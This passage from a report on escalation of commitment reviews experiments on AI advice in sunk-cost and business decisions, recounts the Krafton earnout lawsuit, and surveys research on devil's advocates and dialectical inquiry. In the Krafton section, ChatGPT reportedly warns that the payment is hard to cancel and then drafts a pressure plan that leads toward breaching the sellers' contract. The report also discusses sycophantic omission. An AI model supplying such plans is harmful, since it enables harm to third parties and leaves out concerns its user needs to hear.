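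The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a British government unit, directly tested AI advice on a sunk-cost decision. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting and that a local library then offered a better room for free.

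In the scenario, half of the participants had already paid the hotel's full, nonrefundable $300 fee. The others had paid a $30 deposit and would owe another $270 on the day. The library was the better choice in both cases.

BIT divided participants into four groups. The first had no AI. The second could consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but its chatbot asked questions to encourage reflection and did not give answers. The percentages below are BIT's statistical estimates.

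| Group | Chose the hotel after paying $30 | Chose the hotel after paying $300 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23% | 52% | 29 points |
| Optional AI | 24% | 47% | 23 points |
| Required AI | 16% | 32% | 16 points |
| Required AI that asked questions | 30% | 53% | 24 points |

Of the three chatbots, only the one that people had to use and that gave direct advice made the difference clearly smaller than in the group without AI. It told people that the library was better regardless of what they had spent. Among people who had paid $300, the share who kept the hotel fell from about half to about a third.

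The chatbot that asked questions did not help. After paying $300, people who used it chose the hotel about as often as people with no AI. The difference in the last column looks smaller only because more people in the chatbot group also chose the hotel after paying $30. The chatbot encouraged people to reflect, which seems to have led some of them to convince themselves to choose the worse room.

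The last column reflects more than the sunk-cost effect. People who had paid $30 would have to spend another $270 to use the hotel, while those who had paid $300 owed nothing more. Someone who ignored past spending would therefore still have more reason to leave the hotel after paying only the $30 deposit. The share who kept the hotel after paying $300 is easier to interpret, because the free library room was better and neither choice would cost anything more.

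Uneven dropout is a more serious problem. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use a chatbot that gave advice and 65% of those who had to use one that asked questions. BIT found that people who left differed from those who stayed, and calculated that in the worst case this could greatly weaken or even reverse the result. If impatient people were more likely both to quit the survey and to keep the hotel, the chatbot would look more helpful than it was.

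The help also did not carry over to a similar problem. BIT later asked everyone to say, without using AI, how likely they would be to see a film with terrible reviews if they had or had not already paid for a ticket. The effect of having bought the ticket did not differ significantly between the groups. People may have followed the chatbot's advice about the hotel without learning the principle behind it. A manager who gets good advice on one project might need it again for the next.

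The experiment also tested the opposite error, giving up too soon. Participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by a route that made drivers late 11% of the time, compared with 15% for the alternative. Some learned that they had hit traffic and the passenger had missed the flight. Without AI, this bad luck increased the share who switched to the worse route by 32 percentage points. When participants had to use a chatbot that gave advice, the increase was 10 points. An AI adviser might therefore make a manager less likely to abandon a sound project after one bad result.

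The same chatbot made another bias worse. Participants chose between magazine subscriptions, and some saw an extra offer that was plainly worse than one of the others and was included only to make that one look attractive. When BIT tried out the chatbot, it could correctly identify this trick and then recommend the subscription the trick was meant to promote. BIT concludes that AI can slow down a hasty decision but can also supply "a specious rationale for an unsound choice."

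The chatbot in this experiment worked from a neutral description of the problem that BIT had written. Nobody had to tell it which room they preferred or defend having booked the hotel. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an AI's ability to explain sunk costs than about whether it would explain them to someone who wanted to hear something else.

### Executives and business owners

José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders tested people with more business experience in an experiment they described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of Nvidia, the chip maker, and forecast its price a month later. Some discussed their forecasts with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could then revise their forecasts.

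Executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the executives who had talked to each other. The accuracy of a monthly forecast for one share depends heavily on luck, so that result deserves less weight than the change in optimism and confidence.

The cause could be bias in language models' own forecasts rather than sycophancy. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that these forecasts follow recent trends too closely, are too optimistic and have ranges that are too narrow. An executive who saw Nvidia's long rise and asked such a model for help could easily become more optimistic. A model might also be too optimistic about a project after a few good months, even if the manager had expressed no opinion. Peers may have helped because some disagreed, or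 because nobody wanted to look foolish in front of colleagues.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in Kenya that measured the results of real business decisions. The participants were 640 owners of small businesses, from fast-food restaurants to poultry farms. Half received a GPT-4-based assistant that they could consult through WhatsApp. The rest received written business guides, which owners rarely use. The researchers then surveyed both groups about revenues and profits.

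The published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that an AI assistant had no detectable effect on business performance on average. But businesses that had been doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

Struggling and successful owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, averaging nearly two dozen suggestions each, but they acted on different suggestions. Otis and colleagues found that struggling owners were especially likely to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can reduce income or raise costs. Successful owners more often found changes that fitted their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. David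 Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to make good use of AI advice.

This analysis of which advice owners followed was exploratory, and the owners may have differed in other ways. For example, struggling owners might have had less money to try the better ideas. Still, the analysis points to a risk that measures of sycophancy would miss. An AI could give a manager balanced, accurate advice that includes five ways to rescue a project and one good reason to stop it. A committed manager could try the five rescues and ignore the reason to stop, and the firm would still lose the money.

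The result is also discouraging because managers of failing projects may resemble the struggling owners more than the successful ones. If these managers' poor judgment about the business contributed to the problem, they may be the least able to tell useful suggestions from harmful ones.

### What changes when the project is the manager's own

Few of these participants were in the position of a manager with a failing project. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed a leaning only moments before they consulted the chatbot. BIT's participants had lost imaginary money. The Kenyan owners had real businesses, but the researchers did not measure whether the owners were persisting with a failing investment. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment had past behavior to defend, but it concerned a quarrel, and nobody's job depended on how they judged it.

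These differences matter because AI advice seems to have helped mainly by supplying information. A chatbot can draw on general knowledge to explain the risks of a stock fund or the logic of a nonrefundable fee. It usually knows much less about a company's internal project, and a manager who feels a need to justify the project may not mention a failed trial. The AI then can't remind the manager of the trial, but it can still agree that the project should continue. In that case, the narrowing that Conlon and Schwardmann found could shrink or disappear, even with the same model.

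BIT's result is more likely to apply when the manager's mistake is simple. If someone argues that a firm must finish a project because it has already spent $60 million on it, an AI can explain why that is a bad reason. More often, the dispute is about the project's chance of success, as it was at the Shoreham nuclear plant, and no general principle about sunk costs can settle that.

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had no superior who would judge their decisions afterwards. The ordinary chatbot gave them some arguments against the choice they were leaning towards, and these seem to have affected their final decisions. A manager who has to explain a decision to a board may use an AI to write the explanation as well as to think the decision through. A manager who has already decided and wants a persuasive memo can ask for only the supporting arguments.

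## The Krafton case: a chief executive, his staff and ChatGPT

A Delaware lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of an executive turning to a chatbot after a colleague gave him unwelcome advice. Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean game company Krafton, wanted to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) reconstructed the events from a three-day trial and more than 1,500 exhibits, including many of Krafton's internal messages.

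### The deal and the bill

In October 2021, Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also agreed to an earnout, a later payment that depends on the studio's performance. Krafton would pay up to $250 million more, at $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025. The sellers could extend that deadline by six months.

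Each dollar of revenue above the threshold would therefore cost Krafton more than three dollars, until the payment reached its limit at about $150 million in revenue. This gave Krafton a reason to delay the studio's next game. An expert witness testified that the sellers' main protection was a clause that gave control over matters such as launch dates to the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's manager, Ted Gill, for as long as any of the three worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

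The studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* in August 2025 in "early access", selling the game unfinished and improving it with players' help. In May, Krafton's finance staff projected that a successful launch would trigger a payment of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton estimated that the studio was worth only about $93.5 million to the company.

Kim had led the purchase and believed Krafton had paid too much. According to a colleague's notes, he told Cleveland that the payment could greatly reduce the studio's book value, which he "would have to be accountable for". He also worried about looking like a "pushover". He wrote in an internal message that it was "not about the money" and that it felt awful to be taken advantage of.

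### The advice Kim received

Krafton's staff disagreed about whether the game was ready. Some executives said it lacked freshness and content, while the company's creative director favored releasing it that year. Thiago Oliveira, who worked with the studio on Krafton's behalf, told a colleague he was starting to think people were inventing excuses not to pay.

By the end of May, Kim had brought in the legal department and Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development. Park told him that the game was not in such bad shape, and that this could matter in a lawsuit. On June 2, she warned him that even if Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, it would probably still owe the money if the game met its sales goal. She saw little to gain from dismissing them except punishment, and feared "lawsuit and reputation risk".

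Kim then consulted ChatGPT. That conversation no longer exists, but he told Maria Park in a message that ChatGPT "starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out". The word "starts" may mean that earlier answers were more encouraging, or Kim may have been describing a single reply. He complained that Krafton could "only be dragged around" under the contract. Moments later, Park sent him the clause that gave the studio's leaders control.

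At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force, which Krafton called Project X. Its job was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. Kim also asked ChatGPT how to proceed if the two sides could not agree. Will's opinion does not quote Kim's questions, but it includes part of the answer, a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario" that Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations.

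The strategy contained a "pressure and leverage package", a plan for different scenarios and a summary with five recommendations. The opinion matches three of the recommendations to Krafton's later actions.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a defense of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message to fans saying it had asked the founders to lead the game again, and falsely claiming that they were considering it |
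| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code by legal and technical means | Locked the studio out of its publishing account on Steam, the largest online store for its PC games |
| Prepare legal memos, record communications and seek outside advice | Sent the founders a letter with formal demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

ChatGPT also recommended offering key employees incentives to stay while preparing to replace any who left. Finally, it suggested combining legal and financial pressure with support and incentives, so that moderates at the studio could push for a compromise.

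Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month, according to Will. The two sides discussed a partial payment and the departure of all three leaders, but the talks stalled. On June 27, Yoon told Kim that it might be easier to "just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent the three leaders dismissal letters on July 1, 29 days after Maria Park's warning. Its only stated reason was that they intended to release the game too early.

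### The ruling and the settlement

In court, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had hidden how little they were working on games, and that all three leaders had downloaded company files. Cleveland was spending only about four hours a week on the studio's business, mostly on a possible film. But Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles and accepted them. Will considered the downloads wrong but found that the three were trying to protect the studio's work and did not intend to deceive anyone.

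On March 16, 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. The judge reinstated Gill with authority over the launch and extended the earnout period by 258 days, to September 15, 2026. A second phase of the case would have decided whether Krafton owed damages.

That phase never took place. *Subnautica 2* came out in May 2026 and had sold more than four million copies by July 1. That day, The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026) reported a settlement. Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to the studio's entire staff in three annual installments. Gill, who left the company, said the developers would receive significantly more than the original agreement required.

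Krafton made a record second-quarter operating profit, but costs including the earnout pushed it into a net loss (문, 2026, *크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적*). Kim was still chief executive in November (정, 2026, *크래프톤, 누적 최대 실적*).

The Next Web also argued that the game's success effectively proved Krafton had tried to sabotage a hit. The internal messages are much better evidence of Krafton's motives. The game came out nine months later than planned, so its sales cannot show whether it was ready in August 2025.

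### Was this escalation?

The purchase itself was not a case of escalation, because Krafton expected the game to sell well and Kim was trying to spend less on the studio. Krafton already owned the studio and had promised to pay the earnout if revenue was high enough. If the earnout had been an optional investment, Krafton could reasonably have refused to pay $191.8 million for something it valued at $93.5 million. Because Krafton had already committed to it, the comparison showed only that the deal had turned out to be expensive.

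Kim's campaign to avoid the payment is a closer match. He was personally responsible for the purchase, expected to answer for the loss in value, and pressed on after a colleague and a chatbot told him the obligation would be hard to escape. Self-justification is a plausible motive, since paying in full would have made the purchase look worse. His response to Maria Park's warning also resembles the "deaf effect" seen in troubled technology projects.

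However, the campaign had barely begun when she warned him, so Krafton had little invested in it. Kim may also have believed her and decided to gamble. If Krafton lost in court, it would owe roughly what it would have paid anyway, plus the costs of the fight. Suppose those costs, including lost sales, came to $20 million. The campaign would then save money on average if it had more than about a 10% chance of avoiding the $191.8 million payment. This calculation leaves out the harm to the sellers and doesn't excuse the breach, but it shows that Kim could have ignored the warning without misjudging the odds.

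An adviser would need to respond differently to each motive. Better estimates of the odds might help an executive who has misjudged them, but could encourage one who is willing to break a contract if the gamble looks good.

### What ChatGPT contributed

ChatGPT's reported first answer was not sycophantic, since it agreed with Maria Park and disappointed Kim. There is also no evidence that ChatGPT later retracted it, whereas Claude Haiku often abandoned its first recommendation in the pricing experiment. Kim seems to have stopped asking whether Krafton could cancel the payment and started asking what it could do without a deal. ChatGPT could, without contradicting itself, have judged the payment hard to cancel and suggested ways to pressure the people owed the money.

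A careful adviser would still have repeated the first warning in the plan. The summary quoted in the opinion does not mention that locking the studio out of Steam conflicted with its leaders' contractual right to control launches. The summary did recommend legal memos and outside advice, which might have exposed the problem. The rest of the strategy may have contained clearer warnings, or Kim may never have shown ChatGPT the contract clause.

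Omitting a relevant concern can count as sycophancy, but only the full conversation could show whether that happened here. It might also show whether Kim's questions made his preferred answer obvious, and whether ChatGPT raised objections that he dismissed. PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2 mess* reports that he deleted both this conversation and the earlier one, although others from around the same time survived. Kim testified that he had deleted chats containing confidential information because OpenAI might use that information for training.

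Kim also testified that he used ChatGPT to get faster answers, "just like Google search". A search engine could have helped him find the law on earnouts, but ChatGPT also gave him a plan for his own dispute. The plan may have made it much easier for him to act on a vague wish to avoid the payment.

His staff also contributed to the plan. On June 4, Yoon circulated a list of next steps with a draft announcement suggesting that the game would be delayed and that the founders had not been involved in it. Will describes ChatGPT's no-deal strategy after this draft but does not date it, so Krafton may already have been working on its message to fans when the chatbot recommended one. The legal department wrote the letter to the founders, and Yoon proposed going ahead with the takeover.

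*A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus* (Gioino, 2026) gives the chatbot a larger role. The article says that Kim "didn't call his lawyers", but Kim testified that he had spoken to the legal, finance and public relations teams. A photo caption says that ChatGPT told Krafton to oust Gill, but the advice quoted in the opinion does not include dismissing anyone, and Kim was considering dismissals before ChatGPT told him that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

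Krafton disputed the sellers' account before the trial. In PC Gamer's *Krafton CEO allegedly asked ChatGPT to help him find a way out*, the company denied that Kim had asked ChatGPT how to avoid the payment, but his testimony soon undermined that denial. Krafton also said it had offered to extend the earnout period if the three leaders returned to their required roles. Will found that Maria Park had said only that she was willing to help secure an extension, and had declined to discuss details.

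### How far one lawsuit can be trusted as evidence

Will had to decide whether Krafton had broken a contract, not whether ChatGPT had caused it to. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger explain in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the court used the ChatGPT exchanges as evidence of Krafton's motives. Krafton would have been just as liable if Kim had written the strategy himself.

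Nobody knows what Kim would have done without the chatbot. He had a strong financial reason to act, he was already angry about the contract, and some of his colleagues were willing to help. If these factors alone made him 80% likely to attempt a takeover and ChatGPT raised that to 85%, the messages and the ruling might look the same as if he would never have tried without ChatGPT.

Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often AI advice leads to such plans. These exchanges became public because Krafton went ahead and the sellers sued. If ChatGPT had persuaded Kim to pay, there would probably have been no trial and no public record of the conversation. The public might therefore hear only about executives who broke a contract, even if ChatGPT discouraged 99 out of 100 from doing so.

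A single case is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. In this one, ChatGPT apparently gave the chief executive the same discouraging answer as a knowledgeable colleague, then helped him plan around the obstacle. Most of the experiments in the previous sections would not have detected this, because the researchers scored a model's recommendation and did not then ask for a plan. A firm could test for it by asking a model whether a troubled project should continue and then, whatever the answer, asking for a plan to continue it. If the model first recommended stopping, its plan should repeat the reasons.

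## What assigned critics do for group decisions

Maria Park warned Krafton's chief executive on her own initiative. A company can avoid relying on individuals to speak up by making criticism a required step in its decisions. Researchers have tested two ways of doing this, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, but mostly on general strategy questions and seldom on failing projects.

### How the procedures work

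Dialectical inquiry entered management research in 1969, when Richard Mason described a company whose top executives had split into two camps with nearly opposite views of how to run it. With a deadline approaching, they had no time to test the assumptions behind either view. Mason presented both sides of the debate himself, using the same operating figures for each, and showed that every figure could support either plan. The executives had mistaken a disagreement about how to interpret the data for one about the data itself. They then wrote a new plan together.

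Managers on a troubled project can disagree in the same way. One may blame a failed trial on an old prototype, while another may conclude that the product does not work. Repeating the trial's result will not change either manager's mind, but asking what each assumes about the prototype might.

Later researchers turned these debates into scripts. *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches* (Tung and Quaddus, 2001) describes the scripts used with 172 first-year students in 37 groups. The students typed their contributions anonymously into meeting software while a facilitator kept time. Some groups used neither dialectical inquiry nor devil's advocacy and worked toward consensus instead.

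| Stage | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Half the group lists assumptions and recommendations while the other half waits outside | Each half writes its own list, starting from opposite assumptions | The whole group writes one list |
| Criticism | The other half returns, reads the list and criticizes all of it | The two halves debate both lists | No separate stage |
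| Revision | The first half revises until the critics are satisfied or time runs out | The debate continues until time runs out | The group discusses the list again if the vote is not unanimous |
| Decision | The whole group votes on the final version | The whole group votes on the combined list | The group repeats the vote until everyone agrees |

Both procedures require people to write down their assumptions separately from their recommendations, so critics can attack specific assumptions. Supporters of devil's advocacy argue that critics who have not written a rival plan have less pride at stake, so the dispute is less likely to become personal.

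In questionnaires afterwards, students in the devil's advocacy groups reported the most disagreement about the task itself, roughly three quarters of a standard deviation more than students in the consensus groups. Those in the dialectical inquiry groups reported no more task disagreement than the consensus groups did. Students in the consensus groups were the most likely to avoid conflict. Personal friction was about the same under all three procedures.

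These results show that an assigned critic can make a group argue about substance. Neither task had a right answer, so we can't tell whether the group then decides better. Tung and Quaddus's results also look more certain than they are, because the analysis treated students as independent even though members of each group had sat through the same discussion.

### Whether groups decide better

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan asked groups of business students to analyze a company and recommend a strategy. Management academics then rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy received higher ratings on both than consensus groups did. Dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out assumptions.

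*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports the same comparison among fast-advancing middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Both procedures again led to better decisions than consensus, and managers who used them said they had reconsidered their own assumptions more. This time, the two procedures did not differ. With practice, groups using any of the three approaches made better decisions in less time.

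Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the source of the improvement by comparing each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups with an assigned critic or a counter-plan did better than their average member, and generally better than their best one. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than even their average member. Groups that seek consensus may therefore fail to use much of what their members know.

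However, the academics rated plans that nobody carried out. They may have preferred plans that stated their assumptions clearly, as both procedures encourage, whether or not those plans would have made more money.

An experiment that Richard Cosier and colleagues published in 1978 used a more objective measure, profit. 108 business students each ran a small simulated shop, setting its prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second of eight rounds, students received either an expert's plan alone, a plan with a critique, a plan with a counter-plan, or no planning advice. In all three simulated markets, students who saw a critique made more profit than those who saw only the expert's plan. In two of the three, they also made more than students with no advice.

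Researchers call unchallenged advice of this kind the "expert" approach, which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* defines as basing strategic decisions on preliminary analyses and proposals by staff experts. A manager who asks an AI adviser what to do and receives a single recommendation is in much the same position, so the comparison with expert advice is more relevant to that manager than the comparison with consensus.

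*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) also used expert advice as a baseline. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that relied on expert advice or used dialectical inquiry. Groups that communicated by computer considered more alternatives than those that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

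People may also find criticism helpful even when it does not improve their judgment. In another experiment by Cosier's team, 84 business students made predictions after receiving advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. They considered the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate.

### Which procedure is better

Researchers argued for years about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was better, and the results still conflict. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Schweiger's 1986 experiment had found that dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical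 inquiry*, concluded that neither procedure was superior, which contradicted an earlier review.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's. Experiments tended to favor devil's advocacy, while case studies in real organizations supported dialectical inquiry. The case studies are more realistic, but they generally had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether executives would have done as well with a different procedure. Leaders also took part in the case studies but not in the experiments, so a senior executive who insists on a serious debate may account for some of the benefit.

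The results also depended on whether people took part in the debate or only read the arguments. In a 1980 study by Cosier and John Aplin, planners at the charity United Way received a case by mail and worked on it alone. Judges consistently gave low ratings to the plans of those who had read both a plan and a counter-plan, and considered these plans too cautious. In Schweiger's experiments, people debated the opposing plans in groups, and dialectical inquiry worked at least as well as devil's advocacy. Someone who reads two opposing plans alone may look for a safe compromise between them.

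A manager who receives a written critique from an AI adviser is closer to the United Way planners than to Schweiger's groups. In that situation, the evidence favors a critique of the manager's plan over a complete counter-plan, but it is not strong. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, point out that much of this research used an artificial task in which people predicted a number from a few other figures. Their own results suggested that the order in which people received the material could have affected the outcome.

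### When the critic does not mean it

Nemeth's objection to these procedures is that people think harder when they face someone who really disagrees. To test this, she and her colleagues had to separate the effect of a dissenter's sincerity from the effect of the arguments' quality, since people may argue better for something they believe.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives Nemeth's account of the experiment. Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive and exchanged arguments with what they thought were three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high amount. When the third argued for a high amount, participants learned either that this was the person's true opinion or that the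 experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate seemed to think mainly of further support for their existing view. If managers react the same way, a critic who is obviously playing a role could leave them better prepared to defend a failing project.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions that people produced when they heard either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first kind agreed with the assigned position and that the second disagreed with it, but they did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter led to better results than all three.

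People have a sensible reason to discount an assigned critic. Suppose a manager thinks that the example project has a 50% chance of success. A colleague who speaks freely has objected to 60% of past projects that failed and 30% of those that succeeded. If this colleague objects to the new project, its chance of success falls to:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3

This is below the 40% that the firm needs to justify continuing, so the colleague's objection alone should change the decision. An assigned critic objects to every project, good or bad, so both rates are 100% and the estimate stays at 50% until the manager considers the arguments themselves. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, says that group members similarly discount a challenge when they know it is insincere.

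This reasoning cannot explain all of Nemeth's results. When participants knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position, they had as much reason to take the objection seriously as they would from any other dissenter, yet that critic was still less effective. The role itself seems to weaken the challenge, perhaps because people expect a devil's advocate to keep objecting whatever they reply.

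Nemeth told Schlitz that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that even a mistaken challenge can free other people to think for themselves. A manager with doubts about a project may be more willing to mention them once someone else has objected, even if that objection was poor.

The apparent conflict between Nemeth's findings and Schweiger's may come from their different comparisons. Schweiger and colleagues found that managers reconsidered their own assumptions more when they used devil's advocacy than when they used consensus, whereas Nemeth mainly compared assigned critics with sincere dissenters. An assigned critic could easily be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. The procedures may also matter, because in a script like Tung and Quaddus's, the group has to revise its plan until the critics are satisfied and cannot simply ignore them.

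### Which critics widen the search for information

*Productive conflict in group decision making* tested both kinds of dissent with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations. The researchers first asked participants individually which option they preferred, then put them in groups of three. In some groups all three people agreed, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy.

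*Productive conflict in group decision making* reports that real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at keeping groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favored. The groups' confidence helped explain the result, since a group that already feels sure has little reason to look for evidence against its choice.

When a group is deciding whether to continue a failing project, including someone who already doubts it should help more than asking a supporter to pretend to doubt it.

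Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, found a similar benefit in decision quality. They asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one, while groups whose members began with different preferences did so more often.

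A firm cannot produce a sincere dissenter on demand, but it may already have one. It could ask managers to write down their preferences privately before a meeting, and so learn who has doubts before the group starts to agree. If nobody has doubts, an assigned critic may be the only remaining option.

### What criticism costs

In Schweiger's 1986 experiment, however, members of groups that used either procedure were less satisfied, less willing to keep working together and less accepting of their group's decision than members of consensus groups. The middle managers in the 1989 experiment were also less accepting of decisions they had reached through structured conflict, although their reactions improved with practice.

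Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, studied groups whose members each held a different piece of the relevant information. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more emotional conflict. Waddell and colleagues warn that the conflict could make a good decision harder to carry out.

Structured disagreement sometimes strains a group without improving its decisions. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* compared dialectical inquiry with consensus in groups that worked together online. People who used dialectical inquiry felt that they had examined the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no better than those of the consensus groups. They also accepted their decisions less readily and were less willing to work together again.

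Tung and Quaddus's students, by contrast, reported no extra personal conflict. Tung and Quaddus suggest that anonymity may have helped, or that students in Singapore were reluctant to criticize one another openly. If anonymity was the reason, a firm could reduce personal conflict by collecting criticism in writing and removing the names.

A rough calculation shows how much resentment a firm could tolerate. Suppose a consensus group makes the right decision 60% of the time and carries out 90% of its decisions properly. It then makes the right decision and carries it out properly 54% of the time. If a critic raises the share of right decisions to 70%, the group does better overall unless resentment reduces cooperation so much that members carry out fewer than about 77% of decisions properly.

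The balance may be more favorable when the right decision is to stop. Continuing a project usually takes months of effort from people who believe in it, whereas a senior executive can often end one by cutting off its funding. Reluctant staff could still continue it under another name, and the firm will need their goodwill for whatever they work on next.

### Why disagreement among executives is different

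*The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined evidence from 78 articles and found that companies whose executives disagree about strategy do worse, even if disagreement improves decisions in experiments. These disagreements damaged top managers' relationships and disrupted how they shared and discussed information. Samba and colleagues conclude that firms have not yet gained value from such differences.

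Part of the explanation may be that poor results sometimes cause disagreement as well as follow from it, because executives have more to argue about when their company is losing money. In most experiments on assigned critics, researchers decided which groups would have one, which rules out this possibility.

Disagreements between executives also last longer than those in experiments. In an experiment, a devil's advocate stops objecting when the group votes, and everyone knows that the role required the objections. Two executives who disagree about strategy may compete for the same budget or promotion, and each may remember their last argument. Each then has a reason to withhold information that would help the other. A formal procedure may prevent some of this because it gives both sides a turn to speak and requires them to write down their assumptions.

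The same difference may explain why sincere dissent did so well in the experiments. Those groups met for a single task, so their members had no rivalry to continue afterwards. Sincere disagreement may make people think harder about the decision in front of them while slowly damaging their ability to work together. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe both effects in research on teams. Conflict can cause tension and distract people from their work, but a team without conflict may not notice its inefficiencies.

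An assigned critic may stimulate less thought than a sincere dissenter, but colleagues have less reason to take the criticism personally. Nemeth's experiments were not designed to detect this advantage. Rotating the role could help preserve it, since a person who is always the critic may come to seem like an opponent.

### When assigned criticism has worked

Whether devil's advocacy helps a group depends on the type of task. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 study by Murrell and colleagues in which it improved decisions when a group had to settle on one option. It made results worse when the group's output was the sum of everyone's contributions, and had no effect when success depended on every member. Deciding whether to continue a project means settling on one option, so a critic should help there. Once the firm has decided to continue, a critic may become a hindrance while the team divides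 up the remaining work.

Assigned critics also seem to suit important decisions with no obvious right answer. Cosier and Schwenk (1990) conclude that larger firms in uncertain environments benefit from structured conflict. Decisions about large projects in trouble often have no obvious right answer, since the people involved can reasonably disagree about both the chance of success and what would count as success.

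The group also needs access to information left out of its favored plan. A critic can draw out what a quiet engineer knows about a failed trial, but cannot supply facts that nobody in the room has. Waddell and colleagues add that the benefit may shrink when the relevant information is harder to piece together. They recommend devil's advocacy only for teams that already have strong habits of critical thinking and constructive argument, but the teams that most need a critic may be the least likely to have these habits.

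Practice could help such teams, as it helped Schweiger's managers. A firm would do better to introduce the procedure on ordinary decisions before using it on a project that threatens someone's career. It can also combine an assigned critic with a sincere one. When Greitemeyer and colleagues tested the two on escalation, commitment to the losing option fell in groups that had both.

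## What has reduced escalation in experiments and real projects

Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment tested assigned critics in a losing course of action, which most research on such critics has not done. Each participant first said privately how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used the answers to form some groups of three whose members all favored the same alternative and others whose members disagreed. Some groups of each kind had one member assigned to play devil's advocate, while the other groups discussed the choice freely. The groups then made a series of decisions, so the researchers could see whether they kept funding a losing alternative.

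In the experiment, escalation fell in divided groups that used a devil's advocate. This gives firms little reason to expect much from assigning the role in a group that already agrees. If all three members of a project board want to continue, the critic has to invent objections that nobody holds, and the other two know it. In a divided group, someone has real doubts, and the procedure makes it acceptable to keep raising them. The critic may also give a lone doubter an ally. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right.

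People who approved a project together will often agree about it later, so a critic may help least on the boards that most need one. Such a board may first have to add someone with real doubts about the project.

### Giving the decision to someone else

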